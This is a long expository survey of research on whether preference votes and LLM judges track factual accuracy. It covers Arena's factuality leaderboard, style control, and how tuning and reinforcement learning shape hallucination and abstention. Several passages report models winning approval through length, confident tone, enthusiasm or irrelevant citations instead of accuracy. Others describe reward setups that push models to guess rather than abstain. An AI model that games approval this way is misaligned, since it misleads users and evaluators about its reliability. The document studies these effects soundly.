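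There are two good replies to the study by Li and colleagues. First, GPT-4-Turbo both labelled the errors and served as one of the judges, so some of its apparent preference for correct answers is just agreement with its own labels. The researchers checked those labels and agreed with 85% of them. If some of the labelled errors were not errors, people will have looked less sensitive to mistakes than they were. Second, the study itself found that on questions of knowledge, the absence of severe errors was the property people preferred most. Voters do care about truth when they have asked for it and the error is bad enough, but they seem to forgive or miss smaller errors, such as a wrong date in an otherwise useful answer.

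### Style without knowledge

An assistant's style can be a poor sign of its knowledge, even though people who write clearly and confidently often know their subject. A vote for style can therefore miss a factual error. Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of conversations, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). GPT-4 judged that 57% of plain LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 99% after only 20 million tokens of training. More imitation data did not bring a comparable improvement in factual accuracy.

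The fall to 15% is poor evidence that the model forgot facts, because the scoring method may be partly responsible. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a listed answer, so a model trained to reply in friendly paragraphs may lose marks for a correct answer. The researchers suspected that conversational training data clashed with the tests. They also found that training on 6,000 short quiz questions, which ChatGPT had written and answered, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%. The experiment still shows a large improvement in style without a matching improvement in accuracy, which is enough to support the premise.

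Mitchell and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They combined the word probabilities of models of different sizes to imitate a large pretrained model with small-scale tuning, and a small pretrained model with large-scale tuning. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and by its ratings larger pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while larger tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

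Changing a model's style may not require training. Li and colleagues instructed models to show the three properties that a judge favored most. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 14% to 42%, although such an instruction can't give a model new facts. The win rate rose much less with better judges, from 9% to 12% with GPT-4-Turbo judging and from 24% to 25% when two of the researchers judged answers to a sample of 80 prompts.

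A developer can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that differed from the public release. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts and found that the Arena version's responses were longer and more enthusiastic in nearly every case.

It is less certain whether training on human feedback by itself makes assistants overconfident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. They rightly called this evidence preliminary, since the two models also differed in size, training data and much else. Settling the question would require comparing two copies of one model, one trained with the feedback and one without.

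### How the premises combine

A made-up example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose assistant A makes a factual error in 30% of its answers and assistant B in 10%. Voters notice an error one time in five, about the rate that Hosking and colleagues found for ordinary answers. If a voter notices an error in only one of the two answers, the other answer wins. Otherwise the voter chooses by style, and prefers A's 60% of the time.

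In 5.9% of comparisons, the voter will notice an error only in A's answer, and in 1.9%, only in B's. Style decides the other 92.2%, and A wins 60% of those. A therefore wins 1.9% + 0.6 × 92.2%, or about 57% of the votes, despite making three times as many errors.

Suppose the voters are just as careless but have no preference between the two styles. A's share falls to 48%, and with several thousand votes B would reliably come out ahead. Enough votes can therefore make up for carelessness alone. A preference test can fail when careless raters also consistently prefer something other than accuracy. In this example, A ties with B once voters prefer its style slightly more than 52% of the time. If voters noticed every error, A would need about 65%. For comparison, the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment chose the longer of two correct answers about 67% of the time.

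An assistant can win a high share of votes and still make many errors, but it doesn't follow that popular assistants are inaccurate. If the developers who make the best-liked assistants also tend to make the most knowledgeable ones, the votes could still rank assistants roughly in order of accuracy.

### Better judges and narrower questions

One could keep the comparisons but have experts vote, and the evidence for this is fairly good. It includes the planted-error results and an analysis by Findeis and colleagues of 10,000 pairs of answers that experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had all judged. All three favoured longer answers, experts the least and GPT-4-Turbo the most. However, experts are expensive, and expertise in one field is of little use in another. Few people could judge both the actor-critic answer and an answer about drug interactions.

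LLM judges are cheap and have broad factual knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues found that GPT-4 was clearly better than crowd workers at finding errors. But when Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the imitation models with ChatGPT, its preferences followed the same trends as those of their crowd workers, with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams asked GPT-4 different questions. Mitchell and colleagues told it to count factual inaccuracies and warned it that "eloquent responses may still contain many inaccuracies". Gudibande and colleagues asked for an overall preference. A judge can notice an error in an answer and still prefer that answer overall. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes pointed out major errors in a long answer but still preferred it to a short, correct one.

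Wu and Aji's remedy was to ask for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This worked for GPT-4, which had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones in the overall comparison, by 1206 to 1096. On accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher, by 1158 to 993. The crowd workers didn't improve. When asked only about accuracy, they still rated the long answers with several minor errors above the short correct ones, by 1036 to 963. They also rated short answers full of major errors almost as high as the short correct ones, at 955. The experts rated the long answers with minor errors and the short correct ones about equally, at 1044 and 1040, so even they seem to have let length influence their view of accuracy.

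A separate accuracy score therefore helps only if the judge can recognise errors but has been trading them off against other qualities. An LLM judge doesn't recognise errors when a question requires information it lacks, so in those cases it needs a reference answer or a source document.

### Do the findings still hold?

The models in most of these experiments are now obsolete, and so are the LLM judges. Today's assistants make fewer blatant mistakes like "Floga", so voters should miss fewer errors, but the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. There is no known repeat of the imitation, planted-error or assertiveness experiments with models from 2025 or 2026.

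The closest study to a newer replication is *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 from users who compared web-searching assistants on their own questions. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more votes, though the effect of length was only about half as strong on simple factual questions.

The researchers then had a language model check about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly associated with votes. Users seem to have taken a link as a sign of reliability without following it. These are correlations, so some other quality of heavily cited answers may have attracted the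 votes.

The same study contains some evidence in the voters' favour. Miroyan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary Arena and hid the search version's citations. On factual questions, users preferred the version with search. They may have recognised the more accurate answers, or just liked the exact names, dates and figures that searching tends to supply. Nobody checked the facts, so we can't tell which from the votes. Three experts re-judged 100 of the study's comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time.

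Two studies from 2026 measured what people believe after using an assistant, which is a more direct test than a vote. In *The Decision to Verify*, people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right, but trust and familiarity with chatbots both made people less likely to reach the correct answer when it was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people discuss questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average. In the final round, which used questions that people had been unsure about, their average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%.

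## Whether preference rankings track factual accuracy

Voters who miss many factual errors can still rank models correctly by accuracy, unless they also share a preference for something else, such as longer answers. To test this, researchers can rank the same models by votes and by the accuracy of their answers, then compare the two rankings. They usually express the agreement as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls as the other rises.

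### Arena's factuality leaderboard

The best test so far comes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. On 14 July 2026, it launched a version of its leaderboard that combines votes with fact-checking (Arena, 2026). It conceded that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow.

The procedure starts with a random sample of real battles, so the questions come from users. Software splits each answer into single statements, called atomic claims, and drops any that are ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check on the web. It keeps "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but drops opinions about how well the president is doing and details about characters in a story. AI agents with web search then estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using claims that had already been verified, so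 that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should be true.

The average probability for each answer decides the battle. If the averages are *p* for answer A and *q* for answer B, then A's share of the win is

1 / (1 + e^((q − p)/T))

where T is a fixed number that Arena chose so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. Suppose A makes five claims, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.21, and B makes two, with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94. The averages are 0.82 and 0.95. If T were 0.1, B would get 79% of the win and A would get 21%.

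In this example, A made four claims that are probably true and B made only two, but B won because the method scores the share of claims that are true, not the number of true claims. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose of medicine lowers the score no more than a wrong release date for a film.

Arena has separate rules for abstentions. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes any, the battle doesn't count towards the factual part. An assistant that never made checkable claims would therefore never lose on facts, and Arena would penalize it for being useless only through the votes.

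The last step fits one rating per model to both kinds of result. The ratings are those that minimise

(1 − w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting factual results)

plus a small term that discourages extreme ratings. Arena set w, the weight on facts, at 25%.

By the launch, Arena had checked over 2 million claims from about 130,000 ordinary battles and 40,000 battles between assistants with web search. It rated 87% of the claims in ordinary battles true, and 89% in search battles. Ordinary answers averaged five claims each, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic", so some of those errors are trivial. The check also misses hallucinations that no web page can disprove, such as an assistant's claim to have run tests when it ran none.

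Arena found a weak positive correlation between the two sets of scores and called the signals "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as the weight on factual accuracy increased. That doesn't by itself show that voters like falsehoods, because the leaders on any measure will usually look less exceptional on a second measure that is only weakly related to it.

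OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady in the rankings as factual accuracy counted for more, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Arena concluded that people generally prefer Anthropic's models, but that OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual.

The most worrying result is that preference scores had been rising over time at nearly every developer, but only OpenAI had also steadily improved on facts. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, released in 2025, and the Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than the version of Grok 4 before it. A developer tracking only preference votes would have seen progress in many cases where the share of true claims had stalled or fallen.

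The leaderboard's factual correction is off by default. To turn it on, a visitor has to open the filters, choose "Corrections" and select "Factuality". Visitors can't change the 25% weight. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records no change to the default up to late October.

### Rankings by LLM judges

Many developers rank models with an LLM judge instead of human voters. For *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 items that have known answers. They compared models' results with their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge, normally GPT-4, compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge's preferences did not correlate with the measures of knowledge, instruction following or safety.

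The two scores moved in opposite directions for one of their models, a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on a dataset called Magpie. After further training with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its score from the judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Two other models also scored higher with the judge, by smaller margins, and lower on world knowledge.

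The researchers also damaged the answers of their top-scoring model to see what the judge would penalise. Reversing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. One altered answer advised the reader to format data inconsistently "to facilitate easy querying". The comparison is a little unfair, because the sarcastic rewrites changed every sentence and the factual reversals changed only one. But one reversed instruction can make an answer useless, so a 13% penalty seems small.

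In another test, four judges scored correctness, style and three other qualities separately before giving an overall verdict. Models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores and 0.88 with their correctness scores, but the correctness scores were only the judges' opinions. In a closer analysis of GPT-4o's scores, correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, so an answer that read well may have got credit for being right.

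The finding of no correlation is narrow because most of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B. They had learned nearly the same facts in pretraining, so there was little difference in knowledge for a judge to detect. The "world knowledge" score also includes tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, which do not measure factual accuracy in the usual sense.

This result does not necessarily apply to human votes. Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Chatbot Arena's human ratings had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The correlations for Arena-Hard-Auto were lower, at 0.40 and 0.51. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures are weak evidence and don't show that human voters ignore knowledge.

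More recent evidence also suggests that the two kinds of ranking differ. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared judges' rankings with Arena's human ranking using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. The average was 0.48, meaning the rankings agreed on about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

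### Rankings of assistants that search the web

Preference rankings may not follow accuracy more closely when assistants cite their sources, even though citations give voters an easy way to check answers. Miroyan and colleagues' Search Arena study found that users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and that models that cited more sources on average tended to have higher scores in the ranking.

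After allowing for the number of citations, voters also slightly favored answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media, and were slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and suggested that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about news. Those would be sensible reasons to reject an answer, but we can't tell from the votes whether the sources voters preferred were accurate.

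Some evidence suggests that voters notice missing information. Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search won 90 battles, lost 126 and tied 99 against assistants that could search. The gap was clearest on factual questions. But the assistants with search displayed their citations, so some voters may have voted for them because of the links.

Whether a preference ranking seems to track accuracy can evidently depend on the test used to check it. *DR-Arena* (2026) describes an automated test that draws questions from the live web and checks the answers against it. The test ranked models in almost the same order as Search Arena's voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But Search Arena's scores correlated negatively with those from two other benchmarks for research assistants.

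### Style control

If length and formatting distort the votes, one remedy is to estimate their influence and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, on Chatbot Arena. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on their strengths *a* and *b*. With length as the one added variable, the formula becomes

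P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g·d))

Here *d* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *g* is the effect of length on votes. The fit estimates *g* and the models' strengths together from the votes, which is possible because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes the difference in win rate to length rather than to the model's strength.

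LMSYS measured relative length by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. It also included differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, calculated the same way. Length mattered far more, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time.

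The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the variables. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula on its leaderboard for search assistants because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

LMSYS cautioned that its analysis was observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, and the formula can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the reasoning.

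### Does the adjustment bring rankings closer to the truth?

The best check of style control uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French-language conversations. They ranked 116 models using the raw votes, again after adjusting for formatting, and a third time after also adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places.

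On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in late July 2026, turning on its own version of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted ranking will seem more believable to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to be the better model, but that expectation comes from other evaluations, and the researchers rightly didn't count it as proof that the adjustment improved the ranking.

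They therefore compared all three rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The table gives the rank correlations for each benchmark, calculated from the models that appear in both Compar:IA and that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
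| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting the rankings for formatting slightly lowered their agreement with all seven benchmarks, and the full style adjustment lowered it with six. If style control removed mainly bias, agreement should have risen. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the seven results are not independent evidence because the benchmarks share many of the same models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were also missing from the main comparison. So the study doesn't support the idea that style control makes a ranking more accurate,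 though it doesn't show that it makes one worse either.

A smaller study, *RSI Arena* (2026), had a similar result. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Controlling for style cut the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208, but the correlation between human ratings and benchmark results fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model produces false statements in ordinary conversation. GPQA Diamond comes closest because it requires scientific knowledge, but a model can answer many science questions correctly and still fabricate an answer when it should abstain. A direct test of whether preference rankings track accuracy would compare Arena's factuality scores with its ratings before and after style control.

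Style control can stop a model from gaining votes by writing more, but its formula doesn't account for whether a statement is true. Suppose two assistants give the capital of Tanzania, one as Dodoma and the other as Dar es Salaam, in answers of the same length and format. The style difference *d* is then zero, and the formula is the same as it was without style control. If most voters choose Dar es Salaam, the assistant that gave the wrong answer will gain in the adjusted ranking just as it did in the raw one.

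The adjustment can even remove evidence of accuracy. If better-informed models also tend to write fuller and better-organised answers, some of what the adjustment subtracts is quality. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect was bias and how much was quality, and they recommended publishing both rankings side by side. An arena could separate the two only by showing voters the same content with randomly assigned formatting.

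### What a weak correlation means

Defenders of arenas can reply that a preference ranking shouldn't be expected to measure truth, and many of the people who run arenas say the same. Miroyan and colleagues state that they don't treat the preferred answer as objectively correct, and Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference. Even in Search Arena, only 19% of the prompts were requests to look up a fact, so a ranking by factual accuracy alone would be a poor guide to how well models handle the other prompts.

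This is a fair defence of the arenas, but it doesn't extend to everyone who cites them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that voters implicitly assess factuality, and that the ranking can be an "early warning system" for models that begin to hallucinate more. That is hard to believe given Arena's own factual check, which suggested that Gemini models were becoming less factual over time while votes for nearly every developer's models were improving.

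A better defence is that the correlation may be weak because leading models are so similar. A correlation depends on the range of the things compared as well as on how they are related. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it predicts much less about who plays well. If two quantities have a correlation of *r* in a broad group, and a narrower group has only *k* times the spread in one of them, then the correlation in the narrower group is

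kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

provided that the relationship itself stays the same. Suppose preference and factual accuracy have a correlation of 0.7 across all assistants, from the weakest to the strongest. Among a group of leaders whose accuracy varies only a third as much, the correlation would be about 0.31, which most people would call weak. Mistakes by Arena's fact-checking agents would probably lower it further.

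The Compar:IA figures fit this explanation. That arena includes both small and large models, and its raw ranking correlated at 0.75 with GPQA Diamond. Votes seem to roughly separate models with a lot of knowledge from models with little. Nobody has yet shown how much of Arena's weak correlation comes from the narrow range, and the narrow range can't explain cases in which a developer's models became more popular and less factual.

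The narrow range is also a problem for people choosing an assistant, because most of them choose among the leading ones. A ranking by votes can help them avoid a much weaker model, but it is a poor guide to which of the top ten makes the fewest factual errors.

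## What instruction tuning does to factual accuracy

An assistant's error rate does not follow from that of its base model, the pretrained model from which a developer makes the assistant. Nearly all of the assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining, but tuning changes which questions it attempts and how much detail it adds.

### Why pretrained models make errors

A pretrained model will write some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and colleagues proved this by linking writing valid text to recognising it. A model that writes only valid text must give it higher probabilities than false text, so the model's probabilities can be used to tell the two apart. If they often misclassify text, the model must often write errors.

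To make this exact, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Give the model a quiz in which half the texts come from the training data and half are random picks from E. Its verdict on a text is "valid" if it would write that text with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. Then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and m is the share of quiz items it misclassifies. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it classifies as valid and those texts' share of the training data.

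The factor of 2 comes from how the quiz is composed. A false text that passes as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model must write it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The other mistake is rating a true text too low. A calibrated model gives low-rated texts the same total probability as the training data do, so any probability missing from the true ones must go to other low-rated texts, nearly all of which are false.

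Birthdays make m large, because no pattern connects a name to a date. For arbitrary facts like these, a second theorem puts the error rate at or above roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The link is an estimator devised by Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be one not seen at all. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The model can only guess these dates, and nearly every guess will be wrong. So it should make errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. In symbols,

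err ≥ s − 2/364 − ε − δ

where s is the share seen once and ε is a sampling term that shrinks as the training data grow. The fraction compares the two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") with the 364 wrong dates, and lowers the bound by only half a percentage point. Adding abstentions to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model still has to state dates about as often as its training text does. For country capitals, which all appear many times, s is close to zero and the theorem permits almost perfect accuracy.

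The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that facts are independent and that each can be worded in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates if the data contain errors or if a fact can be worded in several ways. A model can make fewer errors when facts follow a pattern it can learn. The share of one-off facts doesn't explain every error. Most published papers appear in several places online, yet models are known for inventing citations. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

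The bound is only useful when δ is small, so it tells us little about finished assistants. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that correction. Later training optimizes for other things and need not keep δ small. The same base model could be tuned to say "I don't know" to every birthday question, in which case it would make no errors and have a large δ. The bound would still hold but would set no useful minimum on the error rate. The model could instead be tuned to name a date every time, and it could then do worse than it did before tuning.

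### Answers more detailed than the model's knowledge

Tuning can add errors by teaching a model to write detailed answers on subjects it knows little about. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by tuning Llama 2 and other open models on public sets of requests and answers, including Alpaca and LIMA. They had GPT-4 Turbo score the factual accuracy and four other qualities of the models' answers to 800 requests.

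One study compared full tuning, which adjusts most or all of a model's internal numbers, with LoRA, which uses less computation and makes only a restricted kind of change. GPT-4 Turbo rated a LoRA model tuned on 1,000 examples as more factually accurate than a model fully tuned on 326,000. The LoRA models mostly chose the same words as the base model and differed mainly in how they began each sentence. The fully tuned models' word choices differed from the base model's throughout their responses.

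Some of the fully tuned models' answers began accurately but went on to include invented details. The researchers suspected that the models were imitating the long, thorough answers in their training data even when they lacked the facts to do so. Some of the invented details came from training examples on similar subjects. When the researchers tuned a model on simplified versions of those training answers, it gave shorter replies and seemed less prone to invent details.

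These were small models by current standards, and their accuracy scores were based on an LLM's judgment. Meta's own chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also beat every version the researchers tuned, which suggests that the problem lay more in the public training data than in tuning in general.

### Facts the base model lacked

Many researchers had suspected that tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size but with different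 shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

The model was slow to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy fell only as it learned them. When half the facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% after 5 to 10 passes through the data and fell to 38.8% after 50. When all the facts were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the base model had reliably answered correctly.

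Few developers would make 50 passes (Ghosh and colleagues made three), so ordinary tuning probably does less harm than these figures suggest. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in three newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak as the models learned new facts, but stayed level when the training data contained only known facts. The researchers also tuned the smallest model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples, which are much closer to what developers use. They tested it on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The share of its answers that the judge preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy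 on facts held out of training fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. These two measurements come from different points in training, so they don't describe exactly the same model.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided the fall with self-distillation, which penalises a model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, training on the same Alpaca examples raised the preferred share to 52.3% and factual accuracy to 85.2%.

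The two teams explain the harm differently. Gekhman and colleagues found that it spread to unrelated kinds of question, and concluded that the model was probably learning a habit of answering without grounds. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts, some about things with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others about random strings of characters. The facts about realistically named things caused errors about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about random strings did almost no damage. A habit of answering without grounds should have appeared in both cases, so new facts more likely interfere with stored facts about similar things.

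A habit of guessing may still reduce accuracy when the model never had the answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on three versions of one dataset. The base model could recall all of the factual claims in the first version's answers, half of those in the second, and none of those in the third. Each version contained the same number of refusals. When asked for 500 biographies, the model tuned only on familiar claims declined 214 times, while the other two declined 13 times and 4 times. Evidence supported 52% of the first model's claims and 39% to 40% of the others'.

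### Rewards that encourage guessing

Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly, if the reward for abstaining is no higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of tests that score only accuracy. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *TruthRL*, using four sets of factual questions. The table shows their average results without access to a search engine for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant.

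| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The third model got the most questions right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it, but it was wrong three times as often as the fourth. The two models differed only in their reward for abstaining, which was −1 for the third and 0 for the fourth. Both received 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

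The training algorithm samples several replies to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If it samples one wrong answer and one abstention, and both score −1, neither is above average, so the algorithm favours neither. If the abstention scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and abstaining becomes more likely. When the group also contains enough correct answers, the average rises above zero and abstaining becomes less likely, which helps stop the model from abstaining on everything.

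Training on mathematics can have a similar effect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning models has concentrated on mathematics and programming and often neglected factual accuracy. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems that all had answers. Afterwards, the three larger models refused at most 9% of unanswerable questions, including factual ones such as where all aliens are located. In some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%.

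Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised the larger models' refusal rates to between 70% and 99%, but raised the smallest model's rate much less. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by a few points. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because all the factual questions in the tests were unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

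### How a model comes to answer instead of abstaining

Models often carry some internal signal that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before writing each word, a model gives every candidate a score. The researchers took the score of the top candidate for beginning an answer and subtracted the score of the top candidate for beginning an abstention, such as the first word of "Don't know". A positive difference meant that the model favoured answering, and the sign of the difference matched whether the model answered or abstained about 98% of the time.

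This difference is the sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the ones that mattered. They found a small group in each model, typically about 5% of the components. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%.

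Strengthening the late components made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions, but they also declined more answerable ones. Training a small separate program to read the whole group and decide whether to answer worked better. It was right 81% of the time, 12 points more than the models' own tendency to answer or abstain, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. Evidently the models contained information about what they could answer that their replies did not reflect.

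The study doesn't show that tuning caused the problem, because it didn't compare the tuned models with their base models. It also covers only questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. An assistant that gives the wrong date for a real event may be making a different kind of mistake.

### Rewards for factual accuracy

Developers can also reward accuracy directly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a second model found no contradiction between its answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. They also trained copies with two other rewards, an LLM judge's score for general quality and the share of an answer's claims that web pages supported. All the copies started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which was already fully instruction-tuned.

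| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| General quality, marked by an LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The first, second and fourth models score almost equally well on AlpacaEval, although the share of wrong claims in their long answers ranges from 37.5% to 65.4%. With the imitation models of 2023, it was somewhat unclear whether raters had missed errors or had judged answers that contained few. The three models here share a starting model and differ greatly in factual accuracy, yet the LLM judge's preferences barely reflect that difference.

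The third model shows why a factuality reward needs care. It could raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements or by keeping to generalities, and the judge rated its answers much lower. The all-or-nothing reward can also be exploited, because a very short answer contains little to contradict. Chen and colleagues prevented this with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model.

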